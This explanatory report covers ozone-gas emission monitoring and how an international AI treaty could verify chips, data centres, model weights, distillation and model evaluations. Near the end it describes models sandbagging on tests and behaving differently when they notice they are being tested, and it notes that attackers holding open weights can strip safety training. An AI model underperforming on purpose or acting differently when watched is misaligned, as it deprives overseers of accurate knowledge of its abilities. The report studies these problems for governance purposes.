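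Measuring a gas in the air also does not show whether its source is legal. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, explain that the Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products, on the assumption that only about 0.5 per cent leaks. Carbon tetrachloride is one such raw material, so a plume of it over an industrial district could come from a secret CFC-11 plant or from a lawful factory with bad seals. Only an on-site inspection could determine which.

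Finally, an inversion can locate emissions only to the level of a province. Air from several industrial towns mixes within hours, and the models behind the Taiwanese study divided the ground into squares about 25 kilometres across. That is precise enough to tell a government where to look, but not to accuse a company. The Montreal Protocol also gives nobody the power to inspect a suspected site, so in 2018 and 2019 only China could decide to send inspectors. If a government ran the illegal plants itself, there would be plenty of outside evidence against it but no way for inspectors to enter, as with Assad's Syria.

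### Monitoring in 2025 and 2026

The Gosan and Hateruma stations were in the right place partly by luck. The same rise from a region without stations would have shown up in the global total but could not have been traced to its source, which is more or less what happened with the part of the rise that nobody has located. Several regions have no stations, according to NRDC, an American environmental group.

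Filling the gaps in monitoring has taken a long time. CFC-11 made monitoring a priority, according to *Expanding the Watch*, an article for the World Meteorological Organization (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026). The treaty's scientific panel then concluded that regional monitoring was not good enough to find the source of unexpected emissions. In 2021 governments asked for a study of the gaps, in 2023 for possible locations and costs, and in 2024 for evaluations of particular sites, setting aside $400,000 for a first round. In 2025 they moved on to pilot projects and ways to pay for them, while the Ozone Secretariat (2025) reported to that year's meeting that officials were still refining the cost estimates.

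At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, governments discussed new monitoring stations, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on terms for host countries and made no decision. The Ozone Secretariat lists governance, money, data-sharing and liability among the subjects of the talks. Countries may hesitate to host a station because it could collect evidence against their own industry or a neighbour's.

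Coverage is also patchy over time. Even for China, estimates of CFC-12 emissions from air measurements were lacking after 2020, according to Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*. They found that emissions had continued to fall. CFC-12 often comes out of the same process as CFC-11, so the decline is some evidence that illegal production has not restarted, but it is weak evidence because a plant can be run to make mostly CFC-11. The full text of the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), from the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme, is due at the end of the year and will update global trends.

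Good air measurements have also shown higher than expected emissions of HFC-23 for years, but nobody has followed them up on the ground. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22. The Kigali Amendment, which governments added to the treaty in 2016, requires countries to report and reduce these emissions. Based on known sources and the amounts governments say they have destroyed, emissions should have been between 1,600 and 3,700 tonnes in 2023. Dulguerov and colleagues put them at about 14,200 tonnes based on air measurements, nearly four times the higher figure.

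This discrepancy is proportionally much larger than the one for CFC-11, and showing it does not require a subtle argument about winds or old foam. Either some plants are venting gas that they or their governments report as destroyed, or there is an unidentified source. To find out which, someone would have to check the destruction equipment at the factories. In Kigali, governments encouraged each other to share emissions data voluntarily and asked the scientific panel for more analysis. They also discussed better licensing, better reporting and measures against illegal trade, but failed to agree and postponed the matter until 2027.

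## AI chips and data centres: what a complete count would need

No treaty limits how much AI computing a country may own or use, and no government has declared its AI chips to foreign inspectors. There are only proposals, and estimates that outside researchers make from sales figures and satellite images. Under such a treaty, inspectors would have to count physical objects, as they did with Iraq's missiles. They could not rely on detecting leaks into the air, because a hidden data centre gives off heat but nothing that air samples taken in Hawaii would reveal.

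### Why proposals start with hardware

A developer needs data, algorithms and computing capacity, or compute, to train an AI model. Anyone with access to data and algorithms can copy them and carry them out of a building. Compute comes from chips, and a chip can be in only one place at a time. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from the University of Oxford, argues that this makes compute the easiest of the three to control verifiably. Chips designed for AI also outperform other hardware by so much that a developer can hardly do without them.

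Fewer than 20 factories can make these chips, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Most of the chips go into data centres, which use a lot of electricity and need large cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

Harack and colleagues judged that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately assumed a hard case, in which developers can train a model across many small, distant sites with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, spy agencies and armed forces use AI for secret work, and a treaty might have to cover even that work. One of their schemes would install verification hardware in data centres and build another data centre, trusted by both sides, to check computations without revealing them. Inspectors could not attach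 that hardware to undeclared chips, so the scheme works only if the count of chips is nearly complete. The Oxford report is not an independent check on the earlier one, since Scher is an author of both.

### The balance a verifier would draw up

The sum has the same form as the one for Iraq's shells:

unaccounted for = made − scrapped − lost − in store or in transit − installed

Sales records link the two ends of this balance, because they show which customer should have each chip that left the factory.

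Nobody has filled in these entries from inspections, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, has published estimates for some of them. It counts chips in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a chip that Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, began selling in 2022. A newer chip that does 2.5 times as many operations a second counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents.

| Entry | Evidence a verifier would want | Best public figure, end of 2025 |
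|---|---|---|
| Made and sold | Factory logs, purchases of parts, sales ledgers | About 20 million H100-equivalents |
| Installed and running | Site inspections, signals from the chips | About 16 million |
| In store or in transit | Shipping papers, warehouse visits | About 4 million |
| Scrapped | Serial numbers, destruction in front of inspectors | Not tracked |
| Lost, stolen or smuggled | Police and customs cases, spot checks | Unknown |

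The figures in the middle of the table are less reliable than they look. Epoch AI got from 20 million chips sold to 16 million in use by assuming that chips start work three months after their sale, so the 4 million difference comes from that assumption rather than a count. Those chips may be in crates or waiting for a power connection, and some could be in another country.

Scrapping will matter more with time, because Nvidia's chips probably last three to six years and the many bought in 2023 are starting to reach the end of their lives. A state that reported shredding 30,000 worn-out chips with no inspectors present would be repeating what Iraq did when it destroyed weapons unilaterally, and a working chip is much easier to hide than a missile.

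### How small an error matters

Suppose a treaty banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a run. An H100 can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format long used for training. It spends part of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations is a fair working figure. In 90 days one chip would do:

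4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations

The banned run would therefore need:

10²⁶ / (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips

A register of the world's AI chips would have to be accurate enough to show that 32,000 were missing. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* lists estimated sales by quarter and type of chip. The middle estimates add up to about 19.3 million chips from the start of 2022 to September 2025. An error of 1 per cent in the register would leave 193,000 chips unaccounted for, enough for six training runs of 32,000 chips each. To keep the number missing below what one run needs, the error would have to stay under 0.17 per cent, slightly better than the 0.2 per cent that the IAEA expects of a uranium enrichment plant.

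Chips come in whole numbers and have serial numbers, so a good register could in principle account for every one, as it could for shells. But the threshold of 32,000 is generous, because it assumes H100s running for 90 days. A cheater with Nvidia's newer B300 chips would need only about 13,000, and one willing to wait a year could manage with about 8,000 H100s. A count of chips alone would therefore mislead, and inspectors would need to weight each type by its speed.

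The stock is also growing fast. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and a 1 per cent error would equal the computing power needed for about fifteen runs. Josh You also reports, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, in the third quarter of 2026. This one supplier therefore shipped about 22,000 H100-equivalents a day. A register that recorded those deliveries two days late would be missing more than a whole run's worth of chips, which would make a diversion hard to distinguish from late paperwork.

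### Factory and sales records

Inspectors would want to start at the factories to get a complete production figure, which inspectors in Iraq had for imported missiles but for almost nothing else. A chip plant prints many chips on each round slice of silicon, called a wafer, and some always fail. The share that works, called the yield, is hard for an outsider to check. If a plant printed 600,000 chips and 72 per cent of them worked, it could hide 12,000 working chips among the rejects by reporting a yield of 70 per cent. Iraq used a similar excuse, blaming spills and poor records for missing chemicals.

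Records of parts purchases can help inspectors check how many AI chips a firm has made. Every advanced AI chip needs several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only a handful of companies make, so memory deliveries limit how many chips a firm could have assembled. Inspectors used the same method in Iraq, where purchases of growth media helped expose the anthrax programme. The check is less useful against a country that makes its own memory and chips, because one government would control both sets of records.

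Current estimates of AI chip numbers come from accounts written for investors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates Nvidia's output by taking the company's reported revenue from AI hardware, splitting it between chip models using remarks made to investors, and dividing by an estimated price. This gave 2.54 million chips of the Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, up to October 2025. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the number at 3 million, excluding China. The difference of 460,000 chips is equal to about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, or some 36 runs of 10²⁶ operations. It is probably innocent, as Epoch AI may have set its prices slightly too high or misjudged the mix of models.

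Huang said 6 million because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately. Unless the treaty defined what counts as one chip, a declaration could be off by a factor of two for the same reason, without anyone lying.

Nvidia's figures are the best available. Most of Epoch AI's estimates in *AI Chip Sales* have a 90 per cent range spanning a factor of about two. Epoch is least sure about Amazon's chips, and it relies on outside analysts for Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer. The database leaves out smaller makers and gaming chips, and it does not subtract retired chips. These choices are sensible for studying the industry, but they would leave a declaration incomplete.

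### Smuggled chips and rented ones

A manufacturer's records also stop at the sale. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so there is reason to track where they go. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified under oath to two committees of the House of Representatives. EconoTimes' *Meeks Says NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Acknowledged Chip Diversion to China* (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of the committees, said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged some Nvidia chips were diverted to China. Huang had also stated in writing that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under scrutiny, had not diverted any. Both statements can be true if the chips went through other buyers.

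Gioino (2026) reports in *'Troubling and potentially telling'* that Huang's defence is that Nvidia did not know, and that a Republican senator wants to see Commerce Department letters that would show what officials had told the company. The committees counted 122 answers of "I don't know" in the transcript, according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). A chief executive may not know what the sales department knows, so the count is weak evidence of what Nvidia's files contain. Still, nobody at the hearings said how many chips had gone missing, a figure that a balance needs.

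Renting poses a different problem, because a Chinese company can hire computing time in a data centre in Malaysia or Texas while every chip stays where the register lists it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese firms could be using anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents in this way. As far as its author knows, cloud companies do not share this information with the public or the American government.

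The United States has begun to treat the rental of computing power as a kind of export. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Officials will presumably have to ask operators who their customers are, which would improve on the present records. However, customers can rent through shell companies, and the rule is only a few weeks old.

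Two estimates of China's total computing power agree to within 4 per cent, but probably by luck. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that one analyst added up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented foreign capacity and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague started from the work that Chinese AI firms do and got 2.8 million, but admits to a lot of guessing. The first total is also uncertain because it includes rented capacity, which alone could be anything from a quarter of that total to more than three times as much.

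### Chips that report where they are

One proposal is to locate chips by timing their replies to a verifier's server. The server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it that no other chip has. If the reply arrives four milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server, because the signal has to travel out and back and cannot go faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never nearer, and several servers in different countries can narrow down its location.

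This method needs no site visit and reveals only a rough location, so a military user might accept it more readily than an on-site inspection. Scher and Thiergart identify the chip's key as the main weakness. If a state's engineers extract the key, they can load it into an ordinary computer in the right country, which will then answer for a chip that is somewhere else. This would be hard for a smuggling ring, but a well-funded intelligence service might manage it.

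A missing reply from a chip is harder to interpret than a false one. The chip may have failed, its owner may have unplugged it, or it may be on a military network with no outside connection. If 1 per cent of 19.3 million chips did not reply on a given day, the verifier would have 193,000 cases to explain, some of which would require a physical inspection.

New designs would not change chips already in use, so Scher and Thiergart suggest adding a small second processor next to those. If the total stock grows 2.5 times a year, today's chips would be perhaps 16 per cent of it after two years, but they would still amount to 20 million H100-equivalents, enough for over 600 runs.

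### What outsiders measured at Horinger

Satellite images can be used to check a declaration without anyone's permission. A recent study of Huawei's data centres at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much they can reveal. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, Cottier and Bye explain how they estimated the number of chips from photographs.

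The researchers began with the cooling units on the roofs. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the type, size and number of these units indicate how much power the computers inside can draw. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The researchers could make out few or no cooling towers in the northern zone, so they excluded it as unlikely to house AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones had dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

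Next they used satellite images to work out which buildings were running. They found what looked like water vapour over a cooling tower, and tower fans whose blades appeared in different places in different colours. This happens when the blades are turning, because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. By August 2026 three of the four buildings appeared to be operating, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts their power at 170 megawatts. A local government filing suggested that builders finished the fourth in September.

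Photographs could not show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred this from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

That is precise enough for some questions but not others. If Huawei's chips spend as much of their time on useful work as the H100 in the earlier example, the site could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. At the bottom of the range it would take 80 days, and at the top about 20. An outsider can therefore be fairly confident that Horinger could do a banned run within three months. But the range is 105,000 H100-equivalents wide, more than three runs' worth, so an outsider could not tell from the same study whether Huawei had secretly moved 32,000 chips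 elsewhere. Epoch AI also assumed that about 76 per cent of the racks were in use, a figure reported for the wider district. Filling the rest would add almost a third more chips in the same buildings.

Horinger was also an easy case, because Huawei was not hiding it. The company held an official ceremony to start construction in October 2023 and has published material about the servers. A government that wanted to conceal a site could use an old factory and keep the cooling indoors.

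### Why Scher and Thiergart would track chips

Scher and Thiergart think power use would reveal only large secret data centres, although some writers have hoped to find secret sites this way. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes. The world already had around 500 data centres of more than 10 megawatts, and most of the electricity that data centres use has nothing to do with AI. A state could divide the 32,000 chips among seven sites, with about 5,000 at each, and train one model across all of them. Scher and Thiergart expect such distributed training to become practical, and think a state set on cheating would accept a run that cost 30 per cent more.

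Computing clusters are getting harder to find because chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. At that rate, the same 6-megawatt cluster would need only about 1.5 megawatts in three years. China's chips are currently less efficient. By Horinger's ratio of power to computing, Chinese chips equivalent to 32,000 H100s would need about 67 megawatts, compared with 39 for real H100s, and would give off more heat.

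Scher and Thiergart recommend watching both chips and data centres, but they consider chips the more reliable target, partly for practical reasons. Inspectors sent to every medium-sized data centre would find mostly ordinary computers, some of them on a government's classified networks, and would end up looking for AI chips anyway. Counting chips at a few factories is also easier than searching a whole country.

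They are probably right about that, but splitting up a secret run is less safe for the cheat than it sounds. If each of seven small sites had a 10 per cent chance of discovery in a year, independently of the others, the chance that someone would find at least one is:

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

Finding undeclared AI chips at a single site would show that the declaration was false. Inspectors could read the serial numbers and ask the manufacturer who bought the chips. The case for tracking chips is strongest when a foreign company made them. A government that controls its own chip plants could leave a production line out of the declaration, and the search for buildings would then be the only outside check.

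### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspectors could start now, with existing technology, if states let them in. They would count the chips in each declared data centre, compare serial numbers with the register, and install cameras to check that nobody removed any. They would not need to open every server. If 32,000 of the 19.3 million chips on a worldwide register were not where it listed them, inspectors who checked 1,800 chips, chosen at random from the whole register, would have a 95 per cent chance of discovering that at least one was not there. They would have to rule out clerical errors before concluding that a chip was missing, but the checks take very little work for what they achieve.

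The sample tests whether the register is correct but not whether it is complete. Random selection also works only if the state lets inspectors into any building selected. If a cheating state can exclude its military sites, it will put the missing chips there.

People who work on a secret project can fill some of this gap. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower schemes and interviews to be effective, and note that they can cover things cameras miss. Much depends on how frightened the staff are. If 200 people know about a hidden site and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 87 per cent. If fear lowers each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance of a report falls to 18 per cent. Reports can also be wrong, as some defectors' stories about Iraq were, so inspectors would need the right to visit any site a whistleblower names.

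### How much uncertainty is acceptable

People who write about AI agreements sometimes cite a dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union over a ban on nuclear tests. Distant seismometers could record an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from a small earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors. They had once asked for about 20 visits a year, but by early 1963 they had come down to seven. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three and suspected that any more would be used for spying. The two sides never agreed on a number. In August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside. Underground tests stayed legal, and both superpowers continued them for more than 25 years.

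These invented numbers illustrate the dispute between the two sides. Suppose there were 50 unexplained tremors a year and one was a bomb. Seven random inspections would have a 14 per cent chance of finding it, and three would have a 6 per cent chance. If five were bombs, the chance of catching at least one would be 55 per cent with seven inspections and 28 per cent with three. Real inspectors would do better because they would pick the most suspicious tremors. With either seven inspections or three, a single secret test would often have escaped detection, but a long series would have been risky. The Americans could have accepted three if they thought that one undetected test would hardly matter to a country that had already tested many bombs.

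How accurate a chip register has to be depends on how much harm one secret run could do. If the purpose of an AI treaty is to slow the leading developers down, one secret run of 10²⁶ operations might do little harm, and a register with an error of a few tenths of a per cent could be good enough. If one such run could produce a system capable of catastrophic damage, that error would be far too large, and improving algorithms will keep lowering the amount of compute a dangerous run needs. Setting the limit higher makes the counting easier. A 90-day run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 320,000 chips, more than a 1 per cent error in today's register would hide, but a cheat could still do it with 200,000 chips in under five months.

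Governments could also copy the compromise of 1963 and regulate only what they can see. A treaty could cover data centres above, say, 50 megawatts, which satellites would have a good chance of finding, and leave smaller ones alone. That would be much easier to verify, and nobody would have to let inspectors into a military computer room. But anyone trying to get round the limit would build 40-megawatt sites, each with room for more than 32,000 H100s.

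## AI models and training methods: what a hardware count would miss

Inspectors with a perfect register of AI chips would know where a state could train and run models, but not which models it already had, how it had trained them or what they could do. A state could declare every chip and still hold a dangerous model that it had copied from abroad or trained before the count began.

### Copies of the weights

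A trained model is a file of numbers, its weights. If a model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, the file is a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A 10-gigabit network connection can copy it in about 13 minutes:

8 × 10¹² bits / 10¹⁰ bits a second = 800 seconds

Inspectors could check that a model file was the one a state had declared by computing its hash, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single number in the file, and comparing it with the hash in the declaration. They could then watch an engineer delete the file. This would show that the state had destroyed that copy, but not whether another copy remained on a drive in a safe. Searching other machines for the same hash would not help much, because a cheat could change one number in the hidden copy without changing what the model can do.

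A material balance cannot detect hidden copies of a file. South Africa could not make more HEU than its uranium feed allowed, so a hidden stock would have left a discrepancy in honest accounts. Copying a file uses up no material, so the accounts would look the same however many copies existed. Iraq said it had kept no records of its secret weapons destruction, but inspectors could still count the engine fragments left in the desert. The closest parallel to copied files is Iraq's weapons documents, because the IAEA admitted it could not be sure that Iraq had kept no copies.

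Scher and Thiergart suggest starting earlier, with security strong enough to keep the weights inside the data centre, and then monitoring that data centre closely. This could work for a model that a developer trains after the rules are in place. If staff have already handled a model under ordinary security for a year, inspectors can do little more than ask who had access to it. A stolen copy needs chips to run, so a chip register would still help, but running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did.

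Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and the model's safety training offers little protection. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal 2026 guide to Scher and Thiergart's report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that no existing defence stops a determined attacker who holds the weights from bypassing the rules trained into the model. Treaty negotiators would have to assume that every state already has any ability that can be drawn out of the open models.

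### Distillation

A developer can also acquire some of a model's ability without its weights. In distillation, the developer puts questions to a strong model and trains another one on the answers. The training set can be small enough to fit on a memory stick. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train one of Alibaba's models further.

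In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In a joint advisory (2026), they said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of words) through millions of requests. The companies allegedly sent many of these through a grey market of resellers called "transfer stations" to get round the American companies' regional restrictions. The agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese firms' strategy, and said it had greatly shortened development and cut its cost.

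China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the allegations were groundless and that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including in the United States. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the allegations. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) objected that the advisory contained no evidence.

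That objection is partly fair. The agencies named the American models that each company had supposedly used, but published no request logs or account records. Their dates also conflict. They wrote that DeepSeek used American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 to train later versions of V3, so this may only be careless drafting.

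The ministry did not deny that Chinese firms distil American models. The dispute that matters for verification is over how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

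Inspectors who judged a model by its developer's declared compute could therefore underestimate it. The American agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data. A complete declaration would have to list the other models that supplied training data. Inspectors would have some independent evidence, because the company that runs the stronger model has records of the requests, much as foreign suppliers had records of Iraq's growth media. If the requests came through a reseller, though, the records may show only the reseller's account.

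### The run worth hiding gets smaller

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the gain at about sixfold a year. If a run takes 32,000 H100s for 90 days, as in the earlier example, the number of chips that would give the same ability t years later is:

32,000 / 6ᵗ

This comes to about 5,300 chips after one year and 900 after two. Meanwhile, the world's stock of chips is growing, which makes a few thousand missing chips harder to notice. The table assumes the stock grows 2.5-fold a year from 20 million H100-equivalents.

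| End of year | H100s needed for the same ability | World stock, H100-equivalents | Share of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 32,000 | 20 million | 1 in 625 |
| 2026 | 5,300 | 50 million | 1 in 9,400 |
| 2027 | 900 | 125 million | 1 in 140,000 |

A register would have to become 15 times more accurate every year to keep up. The sixfold figure is an estimate, and the trend could slow. But even if the number of chips needed fell only threefold a year, the run would need just 3,600 after two years. A site with 900 H100s draws about 1 megawatt, a small fraction of the power draw that satellites could reliably detect.

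This problem gets worse every year if the treaty is meant to keep AI models from gaining a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen. If the treaty is meant to stop one state from getting far ahead of the others, a cheating state has to keep up with the most advanced models as they improve, and would need larger training runs to do so.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer responded to an OpenAI proposal for limits on AI development with evidence that the trend has already overtaken the legal thresholds (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan thinks a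 developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ in a single run. California and New York both use that number in their laws to decide which models count as frontier models. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵, which 3,200 H100s could reach in 90 days.

Readers disagreed about what this meant for a treaty. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that methods developed since then would cut this to about 10²⁶. If the guess is right, a model of that strength would still need a large run, which supports Nesov's reply, but the compute required fell about threefold within the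 year.

Kaplan also wrote that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories use enormous amounts of it for experiments, for generating training data and for later stages of training. Spending figures fit this. According to You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the example run would cost:

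32,000 × 90 × 24 × $2 ≈ $138 million

That is about 1.4 per cent of one quarter's bill. Much of the rest pays for serving customers, but a large part goes to finding out which training methods work. A secret project could avoid that expense if it obtained the methods from someone else.

### Checking what declared chips did

A cheater may not need hidden chips, since the declared ones could do undeclared work. Scher and Thiergart describe a check they call compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator logs every job, verifiers confirm the log, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned run.

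Suppose an operator has declared 100,000 H100s, which provide 876 million chip-hours a year. The example run would take 69 million of them, or 7.9 per cent, so verifiers would have to confirm a little over 92 per cent of the hours. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year for two years, a run producing an equally capable model would take only 0.2 per cent of the hours, and verifiers would have to confirm 99.8 per cent.

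Verifiers could test the log by re-running some of the jobs and comparing the results. If 7.9 per cent of the logged hours were false and a re-run always exposed a false entry, re-running 37 randomly chosen hours would give them a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. If 0.2 per cent were false, they would need about 1,400 hours, which is still a small amount of computing. Finding somewhere to do the re-runs is harder, because they need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak commercial or military secrets, and nobody has built one.

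Another method would restrict the connections between chips, so nobody would need to see the code. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Engineers could therefore wire chips into groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Scher and Thiergart think small changes to existing technology would be enough, though inspectors would need physical access. This method also becomes less useful as training runs shrink. If the sixfold trend held for three years, the example run would need about 150 chips, so a single group would be nearly large enough.

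Companies could act sooner on the proposal in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) that they regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that nearly every rule for slowing AI depends on such audits, even rules that don't mention compute. For example, a company that has promised not to use a new model internally could break the promise on chips that nobody monitors. Companies have begun to report some of this themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its compute.

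### Training methods

Training methods are probably the hardest part of a declaration to make complete, because engineers can carry them in their heads. They are also changing quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines data OpenAI published on 13 of its models. Loss is roughly how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case code from OpenAI's own software. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A foreign inspector whose knowledge of training methods is a year old could badly misjudge what a given number of chips can produce.

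One radical answer is to make all AI research public. In AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to do this and to delay superintelligence until 2040. Cotra (2026) summarises the rule in *Total research transparency would be nice*. To a first approximation, anyone can see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and can run any experiment that a researcher can run. Governments could then discuss a worrying method and perhaps ban it. Covert research would lose much of its advantage, since a secret laboratory would have to beat the whole world's published work.

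Publishing efficient training methods also makes secret runs cheaper. The commenter backslashN reads the plan as treating publication as safe because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster of chips large enough to use the results. If a few thousand chips are enough, that assumption is much weaker. Another commenter concluded that covert projects are easier than modelled in the plan, and that a pause could not last as long.

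Companies now do the opposite and guard their methods closely, even from evaluators they have invited in. METR, the research group that published the analysis of OpenAI's loss data, was allowed to assess how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe the kinds of evidence affected.

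That arrangement is better than silence, because readers know where the gaps are. But they still have to rely on METR's judgement, as governments relied on Kelley's for the design of South Africa's bombs, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, allowed for the extra chips that Anthropic would have bought for its researchers and put AI's share below half.

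### What a test can establish

Suppose a state declares a model and lets inspectors test it. If the model designs a working cyberattack, the inspectors know it has that ability, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or they may not have prompted it in the right way. A test result is therefore a lower limit on what the model can do, and it may be far below what the model could do after more training.

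According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. But they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the developer rewards a model for completing tasks well. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than o3 but scored only 137. An inspector who approved a model after pretraining could therefore have greatly underestimated how capable it would become.

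There is reason to doubt that states could declare a model's strength as a single number. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories agree on common limits based partly on loss. Kaplan replied that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't pay for a good loss figure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. That model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would be high despite its abilities. They still think the limit would do some good alongside other measures.

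A state could also cheat during the test by presenting a weaker model than the one it uses. MIRI describes a defence in which the model runs inside a sealed part of a chip that executes only code both sides have approved. Verifiers could then confirm that the model tested has the same weights as the model in use. But a well-funded intelligence service may be able to defeat the security of existing chips, and the method cannot detect a model that the state never declared.

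Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, is harder to rule out, because the right model is present but underperforms. Harack and colleagues list it among the open-ended challenges of evaluating models. Models may also behave differently if they can tell they are being tested. In Anthropic's automated checks for bad behaviour, Fable 5.2 did best of four recent models, but it also scored highest on a measure of noticing tests. Kaplan accepts that this makes the good result preliminary.

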